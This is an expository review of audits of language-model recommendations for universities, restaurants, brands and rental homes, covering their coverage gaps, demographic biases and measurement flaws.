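A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Universities that appear often in similar contexts in the training text tend to get high probabilities. The generative film recommenders described earlier also generate items piece by piece, but each of their codes stands for a film in a fixed catalogue. A chatbot may use several names for the same university or name a university that doesn't exist.

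The software may also discard unlikely tokens. Suppose that after "University of", a model gives Oxford a probability of 40%, Edinburgh 30%, Manchester 20%, California 7% and all other tokens together 3%. One common setting keeps the most likely tokens until they add up to at least 95%. The first four add up to 97%, so the software drops the rest, including Ghana. The University of Ghana can't appear at that point in the answer, however often the student repeats the question.

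Reachability is not a very useful measure for a chatbot, because a student can bring almost any university into the conversation by typing its name. Observed coverage is more useful, but it depends on the auditor's prompts and reference list.

An audit can fail if its reference list is poor. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four web-connected models to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in Europe. The models named only 26 of the 939 LinkedIn professionals on the reference list. A separate method that didn't use the list found 1,876 mentions of individuals, of which only 128 (6.8%) matched the list.

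Matching names is also difficult. One car salesperson appeared in 19 answers but scored zero because the software couldn't recognise names that began with certain non-English letters. Translated or abbreviated university names could cause similar errors. Żatuchin works for a company in the AI-visibility business, but these findings reveal faults in the study's own method, so they are unlikely to be marketing.

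### Three small models and 1,503 universities

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of university recommendations. It covers three small models from 2023 and 2024 that anyone can download: Gemma 7B from Google, Mistral 7B from Mistral AI and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta.

The researchers invented 360 student profiles by combining three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities. Each student was finishing a first degree and asked for three universities offering master's programmes "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The basic prompt gave no grades or subject. They ran each prompt ten times on each model and analysed more than 25,000 recommendations. They used the 2024 QS World University Rankings, which list 1,503 universities, as their reference list.

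| Model | Different universities named | Largest possible share of the list | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 96 | 6% | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 229 | 15% | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 481 | 32% | 61 |

The shares are upper limits because some of the named universities may not be on the list. The number of countries for Llama is 58 in the paper's abstract and 61 in its appendix.

Chance can't explain such low coverage. If each model had picked its three universities at random from the list, 3,600 answers would have missed about one university in total. Ten answers to the same prompt may be very similar, so it is safer to count each profile only once. Even then, 360 random lists of three would have included about 770 universities.

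Depending on the model, between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and the United Kingdom, which together have 19% of the universities on the list. But each model left out most of the American universities. Of the 197 on the list, Gemma recommended 21, Llama 47 and Mistral 85.

In another test, the prompt gave only the student's nationality. Llama most often suggested the University of Edinburgh to American, British, Chinese, Nigerian, Indian and Cuban students. Gemma most often suggested the University of Chicago to Americans and Oxford to the other five nationalities.

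The QS list leaves out many universities. It includes only two from Nigeria, so an unranked Nigerian university can't count as missing. Shailya and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the ranking affect their results. A national register of universities would be a fairer reference for students who want to stay in their own country.

### Differences by income and gender

All three models recommended less prestigious universities to poorer students. The researchers measured prestige on a scale from 1 for the top university in the ranking to 0 for any ranked below 1,200th or not at all. Mistral's recommendations averaged 0.96 for students who described themselves as high-class and 0.57 for those who said they were low-class. If all the universities it recommended were ranked, this would be like a drop from about 44th place to about 513th. Llama's average fell from 0.90 to 0.79, and Gemma's from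 0.65 to 0.55.

Lower fees at the less prestigious universities would make this easier to defend, but the audit didn't measure fees. Its "accessibility" score uses the distance between the capitals of the student's country and the university's country, and penalises distance ten times as heavily for low-class students as for high-class ones.

The published accessibility figures also look wrong. For a high-class student, the score is e^(−0.0001d), where d is the distance in kilometres. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so the score can't fall below about 0.135, yet Gemma's reported average is 0.125. Universities that the software couldn't locate may have counted as zero, but either way the figures are a poor guide to what students could afford.

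The researchers also compared the subjects of the recommended programmes with the students' interests, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Llama scored 0.79 for men, 0.69 for women and 0.63 for transgender students. Gemma's scores were 0.51, 0.45 and 0.35. Mistral scored 0.79 for men and 0.72 for the other two groups.

When the prompt gave only a gender, Llama most often suggested computer science to men, data science to women and gender studies to transgender students. When the prompt added that the student had a strong engineering background, the models still gave women and transgender students many suggestions in social policy.

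### Asking for universities nearby

A student might try to correct the geographical bias by asking for universities closer to home. Shailya and colleagues tested this by adding a request for universities "regionally accessible from my location". The profiles gave only a nationality, so the models could only infer where the student lived.

The request widened the range of the two narrower models. Gemma went from 22 to 37 countries and from 96 to 129 universities, and Mistral from 27 to 43 countries and from 229 to 257 universities. Llama covered about as many countries as before but only 382 universities, down from 481, even though it produced twice as many recommendations.

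The average prestige of the recommended universities fell sharply for all three models, from 0.85 to 0.54 for Llama and by similar amounts for the others. The paper treats this as a loss of quality. Some loss of prestige is unavoidable when a student asks for somewhere nearby, and a student who can't afford to move abroad may prefer a less prestigious university close to home. It is more worrying that Mistral's accessibility score fell slightly, even though the students had asked for greater accessibility.

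*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with models that recommend scholars. The models produced less factual lists when the prompt mentioned South Africa, and accurate lists of similar, highly productive scholars when it mentioned Japan. Requests for local options may therefore work worst for the places the model has the least information about.

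### A country score that one university can satisfy

To compare countries, Shailya and colleagues devised a Geographic Representation Score. The first half concerns how many of a country's universities the model named. If a country has g universities on the list and the model named r of them, this half is

min(1, (r/g) / (g/1503)) = min(1, 1503r/g²).

The aim was to stop countries with many universities from dominating the results. But r/g already allows for size, so dividing by g/1503 penalises large countries a second time. The cap causes a worse problem, because it gives a country full marks for this half once r is at least g²/1503. One university is enough for any country with 38 or fewer on the list.

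The second half is the average reputation of the recommended universities, weighted by how often the model named them. Reputation runs from 1 for the best-ranked university in the country to 0 for the lowest. The final score is the square root of the product of the two halves.

Suppose a country has 38 universities and the model only names the best one. Both halves of the score equal 1, so the country gets a perfect score even though 37 universities are never named. If the model instead names all 38 equally often and their ranks are evenly spaced, the average reputation is 0.5 and the score falls to 0.71, even though more universities are named.

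The published results contain the same reversal. Each cell gives the number of universities named, calculated from the paper's percentages, followed by the country's score.

| Country | On the list | Needed for full marks | Gemma | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 30 | 1 | 7 / 0.98 | 17 / 0.96 | 21 / 0.97 |
| United Kingdom | 90 | 6 | 22 / 0.99 | 48 / 0.95 | 74 / 0.95 |
| United States | 197 | 26 | 21 / 0.89 | 85 / 0.96 | 47 / 0.96 |
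| South Africa | 11 | 1 | 4 / 0.92 | 6 / 0.86 | at least 11 / 0.84 |
| Nigeria | 2 | 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | at least 2 / 0.29 |
| India | 46 | 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Gemma named the fewest universities in Canada, the United Kingdom and South Africa, yet got the highest score for all three. It named seven of Canada's 30 universities and scored 0.98.

Low scores can also mislead, because a country can score zero even when a model names one of its universities. The paper describes India as completely invisible to all three models, but Llama named one Indian university. That university was either the lowest-ranked of the 46 or not on the list, so its reputation was zero, and multiplying by it made India's whole score zero. One university out of 46 is still very poor coverage. But the same problem makes it hard to interpret the scores that fell to zero under the regional prompt, including South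 Africa's for all three models.

Llama's score for Nigeria is low partly because only two Nigerian universities are on the list. The better-ranked one counts as 1 and the lower-ranked one as 0, however good the lower-ranked one is by world standards. About 8% of Llama's Nigerian recommendations went to the better-ranked one, which doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that Llama couldn't reliably name a good Nigerian university. If a country has only one listed university, its best and worst ranks are the same, and the formula divides by zero.

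Two simpler figures would avoid these problems. One is r/g, the share of a country's universities that the model named. With Llama, it is 70% for Canada and 2% for India. The other is the country's share of all recommendations, compared with its share of the list. As with the exposure shares of online teachers' home regions, neither figure guarantees that a particular institution is recommended, but together they would show when a single famous university accounts for a country's recommendations.

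### When leaving a university out makes sense

A list of three universities has to omit 1,500 of the 1,503, and there are good reasons to omit many of them. A university may not teach the student's subject, charge too much, or be very unlikely to admit the student. Prestige can also be a fair reason to prefer one university to another. Shailya and colleagues note that many people in developing countries believe a foreign degree improves their job prospects, and a student who wants one won't welcome a list of local universities.

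These reasons don't explain the audit's results very well. The students asked for universities likely to accept them, so Oxford is an odd answer for someone who has given no grades. When the prompt described the student only as low-class, Gemma's most frequent suggestion was Boston University, a private university in the United States. This suggestion was less prestigious, but there was no sign that it took cost into account.

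Changing one detail of a student's profile at a time helps to separate bias from sensible selection. If changing only the gender replaces engineering with social policy, the difference is bias. A low income can justify recommending cheaper universities, but not leaving out well-known ones that offer generous scholarships. Nationality affects fees, visas and distance, so a Cuban and a British student ought to get different lists. Recommending Edinburgh to both treats them equally in one sense but ignores these differences.

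A university's omission is suspicious if the university meets every condition in the prompt. Inside Higher Ed (2026) tested for this with Belmont University, which hopes to attract students looking for Christian colleges in the American South. A reporter posing as such a student asked ChatGPT for recommendations, and Belmont wasn't among them. It was still missing after the reporter mentioned music business, Belmont's top major.

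Belmont's omission is a clearer case than a low national score, because the university fits on religion, region and subject. But it comes from only one conversation. If ChatGPT included Belmont in half of its answers, two independent answers would both omit it a quarter of the time. An auditor would need to repeat the question many times and check whether the colleges that did appear were better matches.

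Recommending the same few universities can also make the advice less useful to students. Places are limited, so if a chatbot leads thousands of similar students to apply to Edinburgh, each has a worse chance of getting in. Moderate exposure guarantees reduced a similar problem in the simulated shops described earlier.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Language models have shown bias in study advice since at least GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations*, Zheng (2024) built student profiles from California test data and asked the model to recommend ten majors for each. Zheng scored each list by how many of the majors were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, giving more weight to those near the top.

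For students with average test results, the score was half as high for LGBTQ+ students as for male students. The score was three times as high for an average Asian student as for an average African American student, and 30% lower for disadvantaged students than for others.

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six much newer models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and two from DeepSeek. It collected 243,000 answers to questions about American school students. Each question had four possible answers, scored from 1 to 4. For one question, for example, they ranged from a job straight after school to a good university.

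When the prompt gave only a social label, the models' college advice was 0.42 points lower for a low-income student than for a student with no label, and 0.47 points higher for an affluent student. But the models rated African American girls 0.37 points higher than a student with no label, the opposite of what one would expect from the GPT-3.5 results.

More information usually reduced the bias. The average gap across all groups was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete details such as grades and attendance. The basic prompt in the university audit had no grades, so it may have produced larger differences than a real student would see after describing their record. DeepSeek Reasoner was an exception, with large gaps even when the prompt included average grades.

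The choice of model matters a great deal. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with a statistically significant difference for only one of the 14 groups, while Grok favoured affluent students most strongly. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that size alone doesn't reliably predict bias. On a task about personalised teaching material rather than universities, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.20, 0.87 and 0.43, where higher scores mean less bias.

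The preference for richer countries may not carry over to larger models. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models had to choose whether a person from the Global North or the Global South should get access to something. Llama chose the Southern applicant 30% of the time and Gemma 15%, compared with 75% for GPT, 80% for Claude and 87% for Gemini. The order of the options had a large effect, especially on Llama, whose median rose from 5% to 52% when the Southern applicant was listed first. Choosing between two applicants is very different from recalling the name of an Indian university, so a model could favour Southern applicants and still rarely recommend Southern institutions.

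Newer models may have other biases too. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to follow, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. Artificial intelligence appeared in 57% to 86% of the answers, and when it appeared, its average position was between first and second. This may be good advice for some students, but including artificial intelligence in a list of five subjects leaves one fewer place for other subjects.

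Web search lets a model name universities that its training text rarely mentions, but it doesn't necessarily make its recommendations more diverse. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models to recommend physicists and checked the names against publication records. Web search made the answers of Google's Gemini models more accurate but less diverse. This may be because search engines tend to find people and institutions that many pages already discuss.

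The outcome also depends on the search product. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit in which only 26% of the websites cited by Bing Chat or Perplexity were cited by both. An assistant with web access also doesn't always use it. In Żatuchin's study, 23% of the answers from OpenAI's model cited no source, even though a web search was requested every time.

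Most of the 2026 evidence on universities comes from companies with a commercial interest. Meltwater, which sells an AI visibility tracking service, found that Stanford and Harvard dominated chatbots' answers in the United States and the United Kingdom in April and May. It had asked the chatbots for the best universities for alumni networks and future earnings, so the answers were likely to favor famous universities.

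Current assistants may therefore still concentrate their recommendations on a few famous universities, but the evidence is limited. It is even less certain whether they still neglect whole countries, as the three small models did. Testing this would require giving the same 360 profiles to current assistants, with and without web search, and checking the answers against a fuller list than QS provides.

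## AI assistants that recommend restaurants

The audit of university recommendations relied on a ranking that omits many universities. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) compiled a nearly complete list of venues in two tourist areas of Bali, Canggu and Ubud, and then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity where to eat and drink. All four assistants could search the web before answering, yet 85.6% of the venues never appeared in any assistant's recommendations.

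Venues with their own websites and many reviews were more likely to appear in an assistant's answer. Venues with higher star ratings were no more likely to appear, but when they did, they were more likely to be listed first.

### A census of two areas

The list came from Google's database of places. A search there returns at most 20 results, so Pitenin divided the map into cells and split any cell that returned exactly 20 into four smaller ones. Otherwise the count would have missed venues in the busiest streets. Pitenin also looked up names that the assistants had recommended but the first search had missed, which added 70 venues. The final list had 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars.

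The queries covered eight kinds of customer: a remote worker, a couple on a date, the host of a business meeting, a backpacker, a family with children, a diner with dietary needs, a coffee enthusiast and a group out late. Each kind had six wordings, and Pitenin used every wording for both areas, which made 96 queries. In one wording, the remote worker wants a café with good wifi that isn't too loud.

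Over seven days, Pitenin ran every query ten times on Perplexity, five times each on ChatGPT and Gemini, and three times on Claude, collecting 2,208 answers. Software then picked out the venue names and matched them to the census.

### How much of the gap is chance

The answers contained 9,791 recommendations, about four per answer, for only 689 different venues. Some of the 4,087 venues that were never recommended were new or very small, but 72.6% of all venues with at least 50 Google ratings were never recommended either.

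If the same number of recommendations had been spread at random, with every venue equally likely, about 13% of venues would have been missed. Repeated answers overlap, so counting only one answer per assistant for each query raises that figure to about 70%, still well below 85.6%.

Pitenin calls 85.6% a minimum because the census leaves out many food stalls and small eateries that the assistants almost certainly never recommend. A comparison with Foursquare, another database of places, suggests that the two areas have about 9,400 food businesses on the broadest count, which would raise the figure above 92%.

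The true figure could also be lower. The software couldn't match 1,511 mentions to any venue in the census, and some of these may be census venues under other names. If every one were a different missing venue, the share would fall to 54%, but that is an extreme assumption because the unmatched names include closed venues and places outside the two areas.

Some venues were also missing because none of the 96 queries mentioned what they offer, such as sushi, pizza or somewhere to watch football. But many venues could meet broad needs such as a cheap lunch or a family dinner, so the choice of queries probably explains only part of the gap.

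### Getting into an answer and coming first

Pitenin used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a venue relates to its chance of a recommendation when the other measured features are equal. The results are odds ratios, where the odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a venue without a website appears in 1% of answers, its odds are 1 to 99. An odds ratio of 1.92 for websites means that a similar venue with a website has 1.92 times those odds, or a 1.9% chance. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means a lower chance.

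A second model estimated the odds of coming first, using only venues that were already in an answer. Bold figures are statistically significant. Unlike the second column, the first is adjusted for the number of features tested.

| Feature | Getting into an answer | Coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Own website | **1.92** | **1.33** |
| Number of reviews | **1.64** | **1.30** |
| Price listed on Google | **1.54** | **1.32** |
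| Mentions on the web | **1.44** | 0.92 |
| Share of reviews that are recent | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Number of review sites and blogs covering it | 0.90 | **1.23** |
| Star rating | 0.89 | **1.17** |
| Listed on Foursquare | 0.84 | **0.86** |

The ratio for websites compares venues that have one with venues that don't, while the ratios for ratings and counts are for a difference of one standard deviation. The table therefore doesn't show that a website matters more than reviews. A difference of two standard deviations in the number of reviews (on a logarithmic scale) would give a ratio of 1.64², or about 2.7.

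The 95% confidence interval for star rating at the first stage runs from 0.76 to 1.03, so the data rule out all but a very small positive link. The link is clear at the second stage. In the paper's results, the number of reviews and the number of sites covering a venue have higher ratios than rating, although Pitenin calls rating the strongest signal for ordering venues.

The difference probably arises because a search-based assistant works in stages, as a conventional recommender does. It first finds web pages, and a venue that none of them mentions is unlikely to be recommended. The model then writes an answer from those pages, and at that point it can compare ratings.

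This would also explain why a top rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points in an experiment that Pitenin cites. The experiment used invented hotels and showed the models all of them from the start.

### Why a new website might not help

The odds ratios describe associations, so the audit can't show what would happen if a café without a website built one. A professionally run venue may have a website and also a publicist, a better location and more contact with travel writers. The model adjusts for the number of reviews and web mentions, but nobody measured how well each venue was managed. Recommendations could also increase the number of reviews, if assistants send customers to a venue and those customers then review it.

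Another weakness of the second model is that it includes only venues that appeared in an answer. A venue that appeared despite having few reviews may be unusual in some way the data don't record, such as having a famous chef, and this can distort the comparison. Pitenin therefore doesn't interpret the negative result for Foursquare at that stage.

Pitenin's advice to owners to "be documented before being excellent" therefore goes further than the evidence. A better test would be to help a randomly chosen group of venues build websites, then check whether assistants recommended them more often than the other venues.

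### Unstable answers and closed venues

The most recommended venue, Seniman Coffee in Ubud, got 1.9% of all recommendations, and the top 25 together got 28.5%, so no small group received most of them. The Gini index was 0.67 for the 689 recommended venues, and it rises to 0.95 if the 4,087 venues with no recommendations are included.

The four assistants' most recommended venues only partly overlapped. ChatGPT and Claude had 14 of their top 20 in common, while ChatGPT and Perplexity had ten. Only eight venues were in the top 20 for all four.

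Each assistant also gave different answers to the same query. The average overlap between two answers ranged from 0.22 for Claude to 0.45 for Gemini. Overlap is the number of venues that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in at least one, so two lists of five with two venues in common would score 0.25. Rewording the query lowered the overlap, which fell from 0.40 to 0.19 for Perplexity.

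When Pitenin repeated 16 of the queries two weeks later, the answers differed from the earlier ones by about as much as answers to the same query had differed within the original week. The variation therefore seems random rather than a sign that the assistants' preferences were changing. As with the single conversation about Belmont University, one reply gives an owner very little evidence of whether an assistant usually leaves the business out.

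Pitenin found only one venue name that an assistant had probably invented, but the assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times. A closed café's reviews and blog coverage stay online, so it still has the documentation that recommended venues tend to have. Recommending a closed venue wastes the trip of a customer who follows the recommendation and takes a place on the list from an open venue.

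### How a matching error reversed a result

Pitenin designed part of the study to test whether a Foursquare listing makes a business more visible to AI assistants, as many in the industry believe. The study found no statistically significant association (odds ratio 0.84). An early analysis had found a significant one, with an odds ratio of 1.70, before Pitenin improved the software that matched names to venues.

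The first version of the software failed more often to recognise venues that weren't on Foursquare. Suppose 100 venues are on Foursquare and 100 aren't, and the assistants recommend 20 from each group. If the software misses one of the recommended venues in the first group and eight in the second, it counts 19 and 12. The odds ratio for being recommended is then 1.72, even though being on Foursquare had no effect on what the assistants recommended.

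The way an auditor builds the list of venues can also create a false result. Venues with opening hours on record seemed to have about half the odds of appearing in an answer (an odds ratio of 0.54). But Pitenin had added 70 venues to the list because assistants named them, and none of these had opening hours on record because the lookup request hadn't asked for them. Pitenin found the error and disregarded the result.

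*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a simpler mistake in an audit of well-known brands. The software searched for the letters "ey" to find the consulting firm EY, so it also counted words such as "they" and "journey". Correcting this reduced the count of answers naming EY from 2,912 to 437, and the firm dropped from first place in its industry to sixth. An auditor can catch such errors by checking a sample of matched and unmatched names by hand, and should test whether they are more common in one of the groups being compared.

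### Restaurant audits in American cities

Independent evidence matters here because Norly, which funded and conducted Pitenin's study, sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels. It benefits from advice to collect reviews and track visibility repeatedly. In the study's favour, Pitenin published the plan before collecting the main data and reported the Foursquare result, which went against a belief that such companies could have used to sell their products. The study covered only English queries in two tourist areas and used the assistants' programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps.

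Nobody appears to have repeated the census elsewhere, but two university teams have run similar audits in the United States. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent five models nearly a million queries about 304 neighbourhoods in five cities. For each neighbourhood, they invented 320 customers who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby. On average, 94.2% of the venues within five kilometres never appeared in the models' answers. The share was still above 90% for the two newest models, and web search didn't lower it.

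In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the models 100 real venues per neighbourhood and asked them to recommend ten. Random lists for 320 customers would have included all 100, but on average the models never chose 41.5% of them. All five models left out the same 18.8% of venues, compared with the 2.0% expected if their choices had been unrelated. If one assistant never recommends a venue, the others may therefore not recommend it either.

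The researchers conclude that the models omit venues even when given complete information. But the models received only each venue's name and address, so any assessment of its quality still depended on what they had learned in training. A fairer test would also supply ratings, prices and opening hours.

The features of the chosen venues agree with the Bali results. The odds ratios for being chosen were about 1.39 for the number of reviews on Yelp, a review site, and 1.02 for the Yelp rating. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared recommended restaurants with a random sample from city inspection records. When the assistants used web search, the restaurants they recommended had 2.9 times as many reviews as the typical restaurant but only 0.11 more stars. Restaurants in Google Maps' own results had 4.8 times as many reviews, so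 the assistants may simply inherit an existing bias.

AI recommendations could help some small businesses. Chen and colleagues estimated that if 10% of restaurant visits followed the models' recommendations, the average independent restaurant would gain about $14,000 a year, while the average McDonald's would lose about $42,000. The estimate is based on past spending and assumes that people go to the restaurants the models recommend. Independent restaurants that are never recommended could still lose heavily, even if the average one gains.

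The two American audits differ from Pitenin on invented names. Chen and colleagues couldn't match 31.1% of the names to a real venue and counted all of them as inventions. In Bali, 19.7% of mentions had no match at first, but more than a third of those turned out to be real venues under variant names. Some of the names counted as inventions in the American audits may also be real venues that weren't matched.

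AI assistants are much more likely to invent recommendations for professions with little coverage online. Ibrahim and Zaki found that only 10.8% of the doctors one model recommended without web search matched a clinician in the right city, compared with 63.9% with search.

Their results also show that web search can favour quality when a good source is easy to find. For nursing homes, 35.8% of the model's citations were to government websites, mostly official ratings. The homes it recommended averaged 4.44 stars out of five, compared with a local average of 2.88. For doctors, 0.3% of citations were to government websites, and the recommended doctors had no clear advantage in quality. The United States has no national quality register for restaurants, so an assistant depends on reviews, blogs and the venues' own publicity.

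### Brands that never come up

Audits of brands have found a similar divide between prominent and obscure names. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, ran about 37,000 queries on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and checked the search results and answers for 533 brands at five levels of prominence. Every brand in the top two levels appeared at least once, but 48% of specialist brands and 52% of regional brands never did.

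Specialist brands that appeared were recommended 25 to 36% of the time, about as often as category leaders (25 to 41%). As in Bali, the main obstacle was being considered at all. The leaders' result is less informative than it looks, because Jack and colleagues took the top brands from published industry rankings, the kind of page that a search-based assistant reads. They also work for Unusual, an AI-visibility company.

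Żatuchin, who works for a similar company, asked three systems 250 questions about five industries and counted mentions of ten brands in each. The average Gini index was only 0.30. But most of the brands were market leaders, so the index doesn't cover firms left off the list. A census would include them, which is why the Bali figure of 0.95 is so much higher.

The three systems had the same most-named brand for 57.2% of questions in February 2026 and 60.8% in September. Pitenin cites an earlier figure of 41.6%, which Żatuchin has since corrected.

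### When a better option is missing

None of these audits shows whether customers would have preferred the missing restaurants or brands. Lo (2026) tried to measure this in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* for rented homes in New York, where rent and travel time are easy to compare. Lo invented 150 renters, each with a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, a model recommended five homes from 120 real listings, 40 of which met all three conditions. Leaving out a home the renter couldn't afford therefore doesn't count as harmful.

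Lo calls a recommended home "strictly dominated" if another suitable home on the list is at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms, and better on at least one of them. Suppose the model recommends a one-bedroom flat at $3,400 a month with a 30-minute commute. A one-bedroom flat at $2,500 with a 27-minute commute dominates it. One at $2,400 with a 40-minute commute doesn't, because some renters would pay more for the shorter journey. The researcher can make this comparison without deciding how much a minute of travel is worth.

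In the main test, the models rarely broke the renters' conditions, but 39.0% of their recommendations were dominated, compared with 55.1% of random choices. The best alternative was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work. Changing the renter's name made no detectable difference.

The 39.0% figure depends heavily on the length of the list, since a longer list is more likely to contain something better. It ranged from 17.6% with about 20 suitable homes to 51.1% with about 89. The gap between the recommended rents and the best available varied much less, from $518 to $564 a month, so Lo treats the gap as the more reliable measure.

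When renters said that rent mattered most, the model chose cheaper homes than when they put the commute first, but those homes still cost about $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable ones. Giving the model an exact rule to minimise rent made no real difference.

In another test, every home on the list was suitable and the model had to minimise rent. Its five choices included the cheapest home 93.7% of the time when there were ten homes, but only 53.5% when there were 80. Five random choices would include it 50% and 6% of the time, respectively, so the model was far better than chance on the long list. But ordinary software can sort 80 rents without error, and Lo recommends using it whenever a customer's rule is that simple. Removing unsuitable homes in advance helped much less, lowering the share of dominated recommendations from 39.0% to 34.8%.

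A dominated home may still have better light or a better landlord, which the listings don't record. The homes were also expensive, with a median rent 1.76 times that of recent lettings without rent assistance, so the dollar amounts may not apply to a typical renter. Because the models worked from a fixed list, the study can't show what an assistant misses when it searches for homes itself.

Restaurant audits could use the first half of Lo's method and count only venues available to the customer. For a group looking for dinner at midnight, those would be venues whose kitchens are still open. The second half is harder to apply because diners can reasonably disagree about which of two restaurants is better.
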